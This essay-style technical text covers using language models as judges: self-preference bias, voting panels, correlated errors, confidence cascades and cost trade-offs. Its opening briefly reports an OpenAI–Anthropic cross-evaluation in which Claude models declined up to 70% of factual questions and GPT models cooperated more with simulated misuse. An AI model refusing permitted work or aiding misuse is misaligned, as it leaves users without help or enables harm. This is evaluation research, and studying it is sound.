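In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. This let each company see how its models did on tests it had not designed. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual errors. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 was on the whole at least as well behaved as Claude, a finding that is more believable coming from Anthropic than it would be from OpenAI.

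The exercise also shows the drawbacks of outside testing. Each company had to give a competitor access with some safeguards relaxed. The tests covered only models that were already public, because testing an unreleased one would have meant sharing more confidential information. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. A rival also has a stake in the outcome, which an independent institute would not have.

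For most users, an outside organisation makes sense as a judge for occasional decisions that other people have to trust, such as whether a model is safe to release. It is too slow for grading thousands of answers a day, and a company may not be allowed to send it private customer data.

### What an outsider costs

Replacing the judge costs nothing extra if the new one has the same price per token and its output is as long. If the new judge costs twice as much as the strong judge in the earlier examples, it adds about 0.16 cents per verdict. If it is also one percentage point more accurate, the switch is worthwhile when each error costs more than 16 cents. Checking the new judge against human labels adds a one-off cost.

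The bigger drawback of using a third-party judge is usually lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were generally more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On LiveCodeBench, replacing GPT-5 as judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowers accuracy from 97% to 95%, while replacing it with Gemma 3 27B lowers accuracy to 77%. These averages cover code by all 12 models, so they don't show which judge is best for GPT-5's own code, where GPT-5's bias matters most.

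An invented example shows how the choice depends on the kind of error. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer costs $9 and rejecting a correct one costs $1:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Total errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model's own family | 20 | 9 | 29 | $189 |
| Capable outsider | 5 | 45 | 50 | $90 |
| Weak outsider | 30 | 90 | 120 | $360 |

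The related judge makes the fewest errors, but the capable outsider causes less than half the loss, because self-preference produces false acceptances. The weak outsider makes more errors and causes more loss than the related judge. A developer can fill in this table with real numbers by running each judge on a labelled sample of the evaluated model's answers. Adding other models' wrong answers to the same questions shows whether the false acceptances come from favouritism or lack of ability.

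Rankings are more sensitive to bias than single verdicts are. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 favored itself over other models by more than 4 points out of 100. A bias that large could reverse the order of two models whose scores are closer than that. A less accurate third-party judge can still rank the models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model.

Using an independent judge doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, ranked 12 models on questions about Indian financial rules, using a judge unrelated to any of them. The ranking had no positive correlation with one based on strict text matching. For the model that came last under text matching, the judge accepted 94% of the answers that text matching had marked wrong. Text matching can reject a correct answer because of its format, and a judge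 can be too lenient, so a developer still has to decide what counts as correct.

When a ranking includes models from all the leading developers, each of the strongest judges belongs to the same family as at least one candidate. Whoever builds the evaluator then has to use a weaker judge from an outside family or combine several judges whose preferences at least differ.

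## Second judges and panels

A developer who can't find one capable judge unrelated to every candidate can ask several judges and combine their verdicts. Such a panel usually takes a majority vote when the verdicts are "correct" or "incorrect", and averages them when they are scores. The judges never see each other's verdicts. At the strong judge's price from the earlier examples, three judges cost 0.47 cents per answer, compared with 0.16 for one.

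### The arithmetic of voting

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The three-judge vote is right 89.6% of the time. The two extra judges cost 0.31 cents and raise accuracy by 9.6 points, so they are worth adding when a wrong verdict costs more than about 3 cents. A vote of five such judges would be right 94.2% of the time, and a vote of nine would be right 98.0% of the time.

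This calculation fails when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the three is still wrong on 200 of 1,000 answers, but all three are wrong on the same 100, and each judge's other 100 errors fall at random among the remaining 900. The vote corrects most of the scattered errors but none of the shared ones. It is wrong on about 131 answers, for an accuracy of 86.9%. Nine such judges would reach only 89.9%, and adding more could not raise accuracy above 90%.

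### Three small models against GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made panels popular. Their panel consisted of three small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge decided whether an answer contained the reference answer, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows Cohen's kappa with human graders on three sets of factual questions:

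| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets. Its ranking of chatbots on Chatbot Arena was also closer to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against GPT-4's 0.67.

At the time, the three panel members together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. A call with 600 input and 30 output tokens would have cost 0.09 cents with the panel and 0.69 cents with GPT-4 Turbo, which matches the claimed saving of seven to eight times. The panel was cheaper because its models were small. Any one of them would have cost even less, and the best one agreed with people about as well as the panel did.

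GPT-4 was also a weaker baseline than its reputation suggests. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they added an instruction not to overthink, GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed almost three-quarters of the gap to the panel at no cost. GPT-3.5 performed much worse with the same instruction.

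The panel reduced favouritism. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge reported for different models with the accuracy people reported. The panel's deviations from the human figures varied least from model to model. Averaging dilutes a preference that only one member has. If only one judge in three has the 6.7-point family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, about 2.2 points remain in the average.

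### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli measured how often judges make the same mistakes, using a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three collections. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened between two events. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

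These tasks are classification, not grading, so Kohli added 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The column for independent judges comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but errs separately from the others:

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
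| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests and tied with it on MNLI, where they differed by two items in 1,000. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one item.

The last column gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. To derive it, record each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of one judge's errors and r the mean correlation between the errors of two judges. The average error of k judges then has the variance

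v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

For n independent judges, the variance would be v ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On MNLI, the mean correlation was 0.391. Three judges are therefore worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68 votes, and nine are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, the formula approaches 1 ÷ r, so even an unlimited number of such judges would carry only 2.56 votes:

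| Judges | Cost per answer at the strong judge's price | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 cents | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 cents | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 cents | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.78 cents | 1.95 |
| 9 | 1.40 cents | 2.18 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.56 |

The formula treats all judges as equally error-prone, and it describes how steady the panel's average is rather than how accurate its majority is. A panel with 2.18 effective votes can still be less accurate than its best member, because the weaker members can outvote that member.

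### Why more variety helps so little

Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the overlap in their errors. In Kohli's MNLI test, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, since the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern more widely, with higher correlation among accurate models and among those that share a developer or architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges even repeat most of the confident errors of JEV, a decision model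 that works quite differently.

Chain-of-thought made the judges' errors more alike. When Kohli had all nine judges reason before answering, the mean correlation between their errors rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. A developer who pays for both chain-of-thought and a panel may therefore get less from the panel.

More complex ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised the MNLI result by 0.2 points. Weighting judges by how their errors correlate raised RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Dropping judges sometimes worked better than reweighting them. Six of the nine judges lowered the MNLI panel's accuracy, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

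Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three collections with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also checked every possible panel of five and seven. Starting from the most accurate judges, they could always find one or two swaps that made the errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new material.

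### Labels that are majority opinions

The labels in all three datasets are majority opinions, and the MNLI and SNLI items, unlike the AlphaNLI ones, come from a set of cases on which earlier annotators had disagreed. For example, some readers will say that "A man plays guitar on a stage" implies "A man is performing for an audience", while others will object that the seats could be empty. If 55 of 100 people choose one answer and 45 choose the other, a judge that agrees with the 45 is marked wrong. If nine judges all give that defensible minority answer, Kohli's method counts nine matching errors.

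Ambiguity accounts for some of the correlation. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most ambiguous third. Kohli also drew ten labels per item at random from the human answers, so the labels were independent of each other. Even these amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, because people who hold the minority view all count as wrong on the same items. By the formula, that corresponds to correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Ambiguity may therefore explain between a fifth and a half of what looks like shared error.

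Ambiguous items probably don't explain all of the judges' shared errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 people agreed, the panel carried 2.67 effective votes, which is more than 2.18 but still far below nine. On RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote over ambiguous sentences, it carried 1.99. Label errors could distort that figure, since a wrong label counts against every judge that gets the item right, especially as the panel made few errors there. The 22-point shortfall against independent judges on MNLI is the least secure of Kohli's results, because it depends on the assumption that a better panel could recover the majority opinion even when people were almost evenly split.

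Li and colleagues compared the spread of the judges' answers with the spread of the human answers, instead of using majority labels. If people split 60, 30 and 10 on an item, a panel that splits the same way has no error. By this measure, the 32 judges matched the human spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly picked people would. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise these figures above 2.4 to 4.0. The panel therefore held some useful information that was lost in the majority labels, but not enough to justify 32 judges.

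### The average judge and the best one

Verga and colleagues recommend panels and Kohli finds little use for them, but their measurements mostly agree. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with one large judge, GPT-4, which did poorly on this task, while Kohli compared a panel with its best member. The best member also came close to the panel in Verga and colleagues' 2024 results, with a kappa within 0.014 of the panel's on every set of questions. In Kohli's MNLI test, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

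A panel can be more accurate than its average judge but less accurate than its best one, even when the judges' errors are independent. For example, if one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, while the average judge is right 76.7% of the time. Correlated errors make a panel more likely to do worse than its best judge, because the weaker judges agree on the wrong answer more often.

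More recent studies have found similar results. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of a decision model and three inexpensive language models on nine sets of human-graded answers. The combination was not significantly more accurate than its most accurate member in any of their set-ups. Laddha and colleagues also found only a small gain from combining small judges.

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair, because a user doesn't know in advance which judge is best, and Kohli acknowledges that finding out requires correct labels. The best of the nine judges was Qwen3 32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. Among Rao and Callison-Burch's three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate, or tied for it, on seven of the nine sets. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most accurate on chemistry answers and GPT-5.6 Luna on long explanations. A user who had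 picked Luna for everything would have got 39.2% on ratings of assistant replies, compared with Gemini's 54.6%.

A labelled sample is usually enough to show which judge is better. Suppose one judge is right 85% of the time and another 80%, with errors that correlate at 0.4. On 100 labelled answers, the better judge would score higher about 86% of the time. At $5 per label, the sample costs $500, as much as running two extra judges on 160,000 answers. If the job is smaller than that and has no labels, a panel of three is a cheap way to avoid depending on one badly chosen judge. For a larger job, the labels are the better purchase, and the developer needs them anyway to check any other addition to the evaluator.

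### One broken judge

One broken judge can distort an average more than a median or a yes/no vote. Suppose three judges score an answer 3, 3 and 4 out of 4. If the third judge's reply is garbled and the program records it as 0, the average drops from 3.3 to 2, while the median stays at 3. In a yes/no vote, the same error would change at most one of the three votes.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, work out how far the average can move. If one of N judges fails on a share α of answers, and its failed scores lie a distance D from the truth on average, then

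shift in the panel's average = α × D ÷ N

Adding judges reduces the shift for a given D, but if D is unlimited, the shift is too, for a panel of any size. A program can prevent this by rejecting scores that are off the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge that fails a third of the time can then shift a three-judge average by at most about 0.44 points.

Such failures do occur. Among 13 open models, the average share of unreadable replies was 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model, Gemma 4B, failed on 33% of multilingual prompts. To limit their effect, *RoPoLL* uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. When judges rate several qualities, it can also discount a combination of ratings that is far from the others, even if each rating looks plausible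 by itself.

Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median by corrupting 30% of scores, randomly setting each quality to its lowest or highest value. A panel of three models with 38 billion parameters in total had a typical error of 1.18 points when its scores were combined with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 on its own under the same corruption. Most of the panel's advantage over the large model therefore came from using the geometric median instead of the average. The comparison is artificial, though, since few large models fail on 30% of answers.

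When no corruption was added, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the average's, and usually less than 1% larger. That is a small increase in exchange for protection against a broken judge. Retrying unreadable replies, or leaving them out of the average, removes the most common failure without any new method.

Combining judges' scores cannot correct a bias that all the judges share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 that scored ten models' answers on 300 hospital cases, with four scores per answer and more than 10,000 evaluations in total. The three judges agreed so closely that taking the median of their scores had no clear advantage over taking the average. But the panel was consistently stricter than the medical experts, and the researchers discovered this only because they had 300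 expert scores to calibrate it against.

### Voting compared with discussion

Judges can also discuss an answer before they decide. Feng and colleagues compared both approaches by how consistent the verdicts were. One measure was the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places:

| Set-up | Clear gap in quality | Close answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best member of the strong panel | 7.2% | 25.0% |
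| Strong panel, vote | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best member of the weak panel | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weak panel, vote | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 4B in discussion | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 30B in discussion | 26.1% | 51.8% |

Voting helped a little in every case. Discussion, tested with ChatEval, made the verdicts less consistent in three of four cases. ChatEval gives copies of one model different roles, such as critic, psychologist and scientist, and has them talk before the verdict. Fewer rounds, a different mix of roles and simultaneous speaking still gave worse results than no discussion.

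The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the panels used three different models and each discussion used only one. It also measures consistency, not accuracy. Still, neither approach seems worth the extra calls. The weak panel flipped more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When a judge wrote a rubric once per question and reused it for every pair, flips on close answers fell by 16%, compared with 2% to 4% for the panels. The rubric needs only one extra call per question.

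### Uses for a second judge

A second judge is more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for outvoting the first. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and those verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so disagreement was a good warning. Unanimity was weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges, who would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items instead of 9.1%.

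Two judges are enough to flag possible errors, which they do by disagreeing. In the earlier example, where each judge makes 100 shared and 100 scattered errors in 1,000 answers, the two disagree on about 178 answers, including 89 of the first judge's 200 errors. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 320 answers, including 160 of those errors. Shared mistakes thus shorten the list of flagged answers and leave more than half of the first judge's errors off it. A slightly less accurate judge that makes different mistakes can therefore be more useful for flagging errors than a near-copy of the first.

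Some developers go further and accept an answer only if every judge accepts it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database queries, where running the query shows whether it was right. The rule reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and each of three independent judges misjudges 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. Compared with using one judge, requiring all three to accept cuts wrong acceptances from 10 to nearly zero but raises wrong rejections from 90 to 244. That is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does at least 16 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the rule prevents fewer wrong acceptances and adds fewer wrong rejections.

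A second judge from another provider can also take over when the first is unavailable, and a sudden drop in their agreement suggests that one of them has changed. A random sample is enough to monitor agreement. Checking 1% of a million verdicts costs about $16 at the strong judge's price, compared with $1,560 for checking them all. If agreement drops, re-scoring a small set of human-labelled answers with both judges will show which one changed.

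## Sending only the doubtful verdicts to a costlier judge

Disagreement between two judges suggests that a verdict is doubtful, but detecting it requires the developer to pay to run both judges on every answer. A cascade avoids much of the second judge's cost by using a cheap judge to grade every answer and report its confidence, then sending only the low-confidence answers to a costlier judge.

### From a cheap verdict to a final one

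The procedure has four steps:

1. The cheap judge returns a verdict and a confidence, usually the probability it gives to that verdict. When it compares two answers, it can do so in both orders and average the probabilities.
2. A program compares the confidence with a threshold, such as 0.9, which the developer has set beforehand on labelled cases.
3. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the verdict is final.
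4. Otherwise, the program escalates the answer to the costlier judge. This judge grades it without seeing the first verdict, and its own verdict becomes final.

The average cost is

cost per verdict = cheap fee + share escalated × costly fee

The cheap and strong judges from the earlier examples cost 0.0195 and 0.156 cents per verdict. If the cascade escalates 30% of answers, a verdict costs 0.0195 + 0.3 × 0.156 = 0.066 cents on average, or 42% of the strong judge's cost. With these two judges, the cascade is cheaper than using the strong judge for every answer as long as it escalates fewer than seven answers in eight.

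The strong judge's fee in this formula must be its average for the escalated answers, which are often longer or harder than the rest. If the strong judge costs 30% more for these answers, the cascade costs 51% as much as using the strong judge alone.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, give a similar formula for accuracy:

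cascade accuracy = cheap judge's accuracy + share escalated × (costly judge's accuracy − cheap judge's accuracy, both on the escalated answers)

A cascade usually aims to match the costly judge for less money. It can beat the cheap judge only if the costly judge does better on the escalated answers. To beat the costly judge, it would need the cheap judge to do better on the answers it keeps, which is rare.

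### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with the majority of human raters at a rate the user chooses. Suppose the user wants 90% agreement and tolerates a 10% chance of missing that target:

1. People label a calibration set (500 pairs in the main tests), and the judge gives each pair a verdict and a confidence.
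2. Starting from a very strict threshold such as 0.999, a program counts the verdicts above it and the disagreements among them.
3. From these two counts, the program calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The bound is too low at most 10% of the time.
4. If the bound is no higher than 10%, the program tries a slightly lower threshold. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

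With 100 verdicts above the threshold, the test allows at most five disagreements. Six is too many because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time. A user who looked only at the observed rate would allow ten disagreements and miss the target about half the time.

The same difference appeared on Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement. GPT-4 Turbo with a threshold based on the observed rate met the target in 54% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A cascade from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, with thresholds based on the upper bound, met it in 91%.

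The guarantee covers only accepted verdicts. Even the last judge in this cascade can abstain, and 37% of the pairs were left without a verdict. Human raters tended to disagree more about those pairs. A user who needs a verdict on every pair must send the rest to people or give up the guarantee.

Getting a good confidence score can also use up the savings. GPT-4's own probabilities were much too high, so Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times with different few-shot examples and averaged the results. This roughly halved the error in GPT-4's confidence on one dataset, but on Chatbot Arena it made the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call per pair. One prompt per judge was clearly better value there. It cost about two-thirds as much as the single GPT-4 call and still decided 60.9% of the pairs, compared with 63.2% for five prompts.

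The guarantee depends on the calibration set being a random sample of the material the judge will grade later. It applies to average agreement with people, so agreement may be much lower on one topic than on another, and the people may be wrong. The method works best when disagreements become more common as confidence falls. If they don't, the program may stop early and accept few verdicts.

Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of the sampling assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and grading answers from others, and the cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time. A change of task is a bigger risk. Rafe and Das found that, with a 5% error target, the decision model JEV could accept more than 90% of its decisions when sorting requests to a virtual assistant, but only 17% on business workflows such as invoice processing. Under a stricter method with a formal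 guarantee, the share for assistant requests fell to 53%.

### Decision models and current fees

A decision model such as JEV suits the first stage well because it returns a probability with every verdict. The developer sends it the text, a question and the permitted answers, and it returns the verdict in a single pass. The answers can be labels, yes or no, or points on an ordered scale. JEV costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free.

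These probabilities depend somewhat on how the developer phrases the question. When Li and colleagues asked JEV the same question as a choice between two labels and as a yes/no question, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average. A threshold set for one form may therefore not suit the other.

JEV now has alternatives. Perplexity's Decider, released in October 2026 with downloadable weights, costs $0.02 per million input tokens. Li and colleagues found that the best open decision models now match JEV's accuracy.

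They also measured accuracy, fees and waiting times for current judges in September 2026, with most of the reasoning models set to low effort:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Fee per 1,000 verdicts | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | $0.044 | 0.15 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% | 86.1% | $0.39 | 0.55 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 76.0% | 83.7% | $0.51 | 0.87 s |
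| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | $4.19 | 1.68 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 90.9% | 88.9% | $4.81 | 1.44 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | $5.04 | 3.14 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | $5.89 | 2.28 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.9% | $6.09 | 1.74 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% | 88.4% | $12.18 | 1.89 s |

JEV matches GPT-6 on RewardBench but trails it by 14.6 points on JudgeBench. It does well when the judge can reach a verdict just by reading the text. On chat quality, refusals and whether evidence supports an answer, it scores within about two points of GPT-6 or slightly above it. When the judge has to derive or check a result, JEV trails by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles.

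The results on code suggest that the gap between the two judges depends less on the subject than on the work the judge has to do. Both scored 99% to 100% on code-repair pairs whose bugs are visible in the text. On LiveCodeBench problems, where the judge has to trace what the program does, JEV scored 21 points lower than the other judge.

### JEV first, GPT-6 second

JEV's confidence tracked its accuracy well. Across 4,850 items, it was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when its confidence was 1. At a threshold of 0.9, JEV would keep 3,744 verdicts, and on these JEV and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate (94.7% and 94.4%). On the other 1,106, GPT-6 was more accurate (75.0% versus 67.7% for JEV).

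Li and colleagues then tested cascades with thresholds fixed in advance. In the first test, they chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs and applied it to 1,610 others. The second test used two new sets on which JEV was known to be weak: PPE, which contains correct and incorrect answers to knowledge, maths, coding and instruction-following tasks, and a version of JudgeBench with answers by Claude. They set a separate threshold for each set using 100 labelled pairs, which gave 0.95 and 0.99.

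| Test pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| First test, total (1,610) | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41.4% |
| PPE (400) | 67.8% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers (170) | 89.4% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91.0% |
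| Second test, total (570) | 74.2% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 75.5% |

In the first test, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its cost. Most of that saving comes from RewardBench, which supplies 83% of the pairs. In the second test, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but cost only a quarter less, because JEV could settle few pairs on its own.

The 0.9-point lead may not be real, because it comes from RewardBench pairs where the dataset's labels favour JEV over GPT-6. A member of the research team checked 29 RewardBench disagreements between the two judges without seeing the labels or the verdicts. They agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and JEV on five, and left seven undecided. With better labels, the cascade might only tie with GPT-6, but it would still be much cheaper.

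On the 4,850 items, the cascade cost $2.50 per 1,000 verdicts and was about 1.9 points more accurate than a single JEV call. It therefore pays for itself once a wrong verdict costs more than about 13 cents, compared with 44 cents for using GPT-6 throughout. Escalating to GPT-5.6 instead gave 91.2% accuracy for $1.30 per 1,000 verdicts, which lowers the break-even point to about 4 cents. Li and colleagues calculated these results on the same items they used to compare thresholds, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

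The cascade shortens typical waits much more than the longest ones. In a live run on 510 pairs, the median wait was 0.27 seconds, against 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. But an escalated pair goes through both judges in turn, so the slowest 5% of pairs took at least 4.26 seconds, only slightly less than the 4.49 for GPT-6 alone.

### Nine sets of human grades

Rao and Callison-Burch got less encouraging results. They tested JEV on 5,003 human-graded judgments from nine sets, which covered chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays, long explanations, assistant replies and several kinds of dialogue. They sent uncertain verdicts to one of three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

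JEV was a good substitute for these models. Grading everything cost six cents with JEV, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. JEV was significantly more accurate in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four.

The cascades also saved money. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost. But the cascades added little accuracy. With thresholds tested on separate data, the largest gain over the best single judge was 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than that judge on six sets. Across all settings with the inexpensive models, including whole-rubric grading and high reasoning effort, no gain exceeded 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test data.

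A cascade keeps JEV's confident verdicts even when they are wrong, but escalating its most confident errors would rarely have corrected them. Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets that mostly use graded scales and checked the three language models' answers on the same items. Of those 252 answers, 96% repeated JEV's mistake, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

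### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Li and colleagues compare the cascade with GPT-6, the judge that receives the escalated answers, while Rao and Callison-Burch compare it with whichever single judge did best on each set, including JEV. By that stricter standard, the gain in the study by Li and colleagues almost disappears. On their 4,850 items, GPT-5.6 alone scored 91.1%, compared with 90.2% for the cascade to GPT-6 and 91.2% for the cascade to GPT-5.6.

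Both studies also found that judges share their confident errors. On the 2,332 items where JEV's confidence was 1, JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two. JEV was wrong on about 50 of these items, so GPT-6 made nearly all the same errors, though some of them probably reflect faulty labels. Shared errors limit how much accuracy a cascade can add, but they don't make it less accurate than the costlier judge alone, which would have made the same errors.

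How much a costlier judge helps also depends on the task. On JudgeBench, one answer is objectively correct and a stronger model can often work out which, and GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Essay grades depend partly on how generous the human graders were, which a model can't work out from the text. People gave 36% of the learners' essays one of the top two grades, while JEV and the language models did so for at most 4%. JEV matched the exact human grade on 13% of the essays, and the best of the three language models did so on 30%. JEV's confidence also didn't show which of its essay grades were wrong, and the cascade that matched the best language model cost 99.8% as much as that model.

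A stronger fallback may explain part of the difference, but its effect is hard to separate from the task's. When Rao and Callison-Burch escalated to higher-priced models from the same three companies, no cascade beat the best single judge from either price level by more than 1.7 points. They did not test a flagship such as GPT-6. On material like the essays, a clearer rubric or a few graded examples would be a better first step than a costlier judge.

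### Choosing the method before any verdict

RACER, a router built by Zhang and colleagues, chooses between a judge's reasoning and non-reasoning modes before the judge gives a verdict. A cascade first gets a cheap verdict every time, then uses its confidence to decide whether to consult a costlier judge. RACER avoids judging the same pair twice, but it has to predict from the text alone whether reasoning will help.

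To train it, Zhang and colleagues ran a judge in both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it used. A small neural network then learned to choose a mode from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of the question and both answers. Training maximises

share of correct verdicts, subject to average cost ≤ budget

On material like its training data, the router was at least as accurate as always reasoning, at roughly half the cost. On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, it beat three other routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points with a budget of four times the cost of a verdict without reasoning.

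Such a router can fail in two ways when the material changes. It may choose the wrong pairs for reasoning, or it may exceed its budget because reasoning takes more tokens than it did in training. Suppose reasoning takes 3.4 times as many tokens as a short verdict on the training data, as it did for safety prompts, and the budget per pair averages twice the tokens of a short verdict. The router can then use reasoning on 42% of pairs, since 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 3.4 is about 2. If it keeps that share on material where reasoning takes 4.7 times as many tokens, the average rises to about 2.5, roughly a quarter over budget.

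In training, RACER guards against this by giving extra weight to pairs where its choices led to wrong verdicts or high costs. In a test with the same two cost ratios, a version that gave extra weight only to high costs stayed within budget on the new material but was less accurate than the version with no extra weighting. Extra weight also cannot prepare the router for a kind of question missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much protection makes the router use reasoning too rarely.

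### What the first judge must get right

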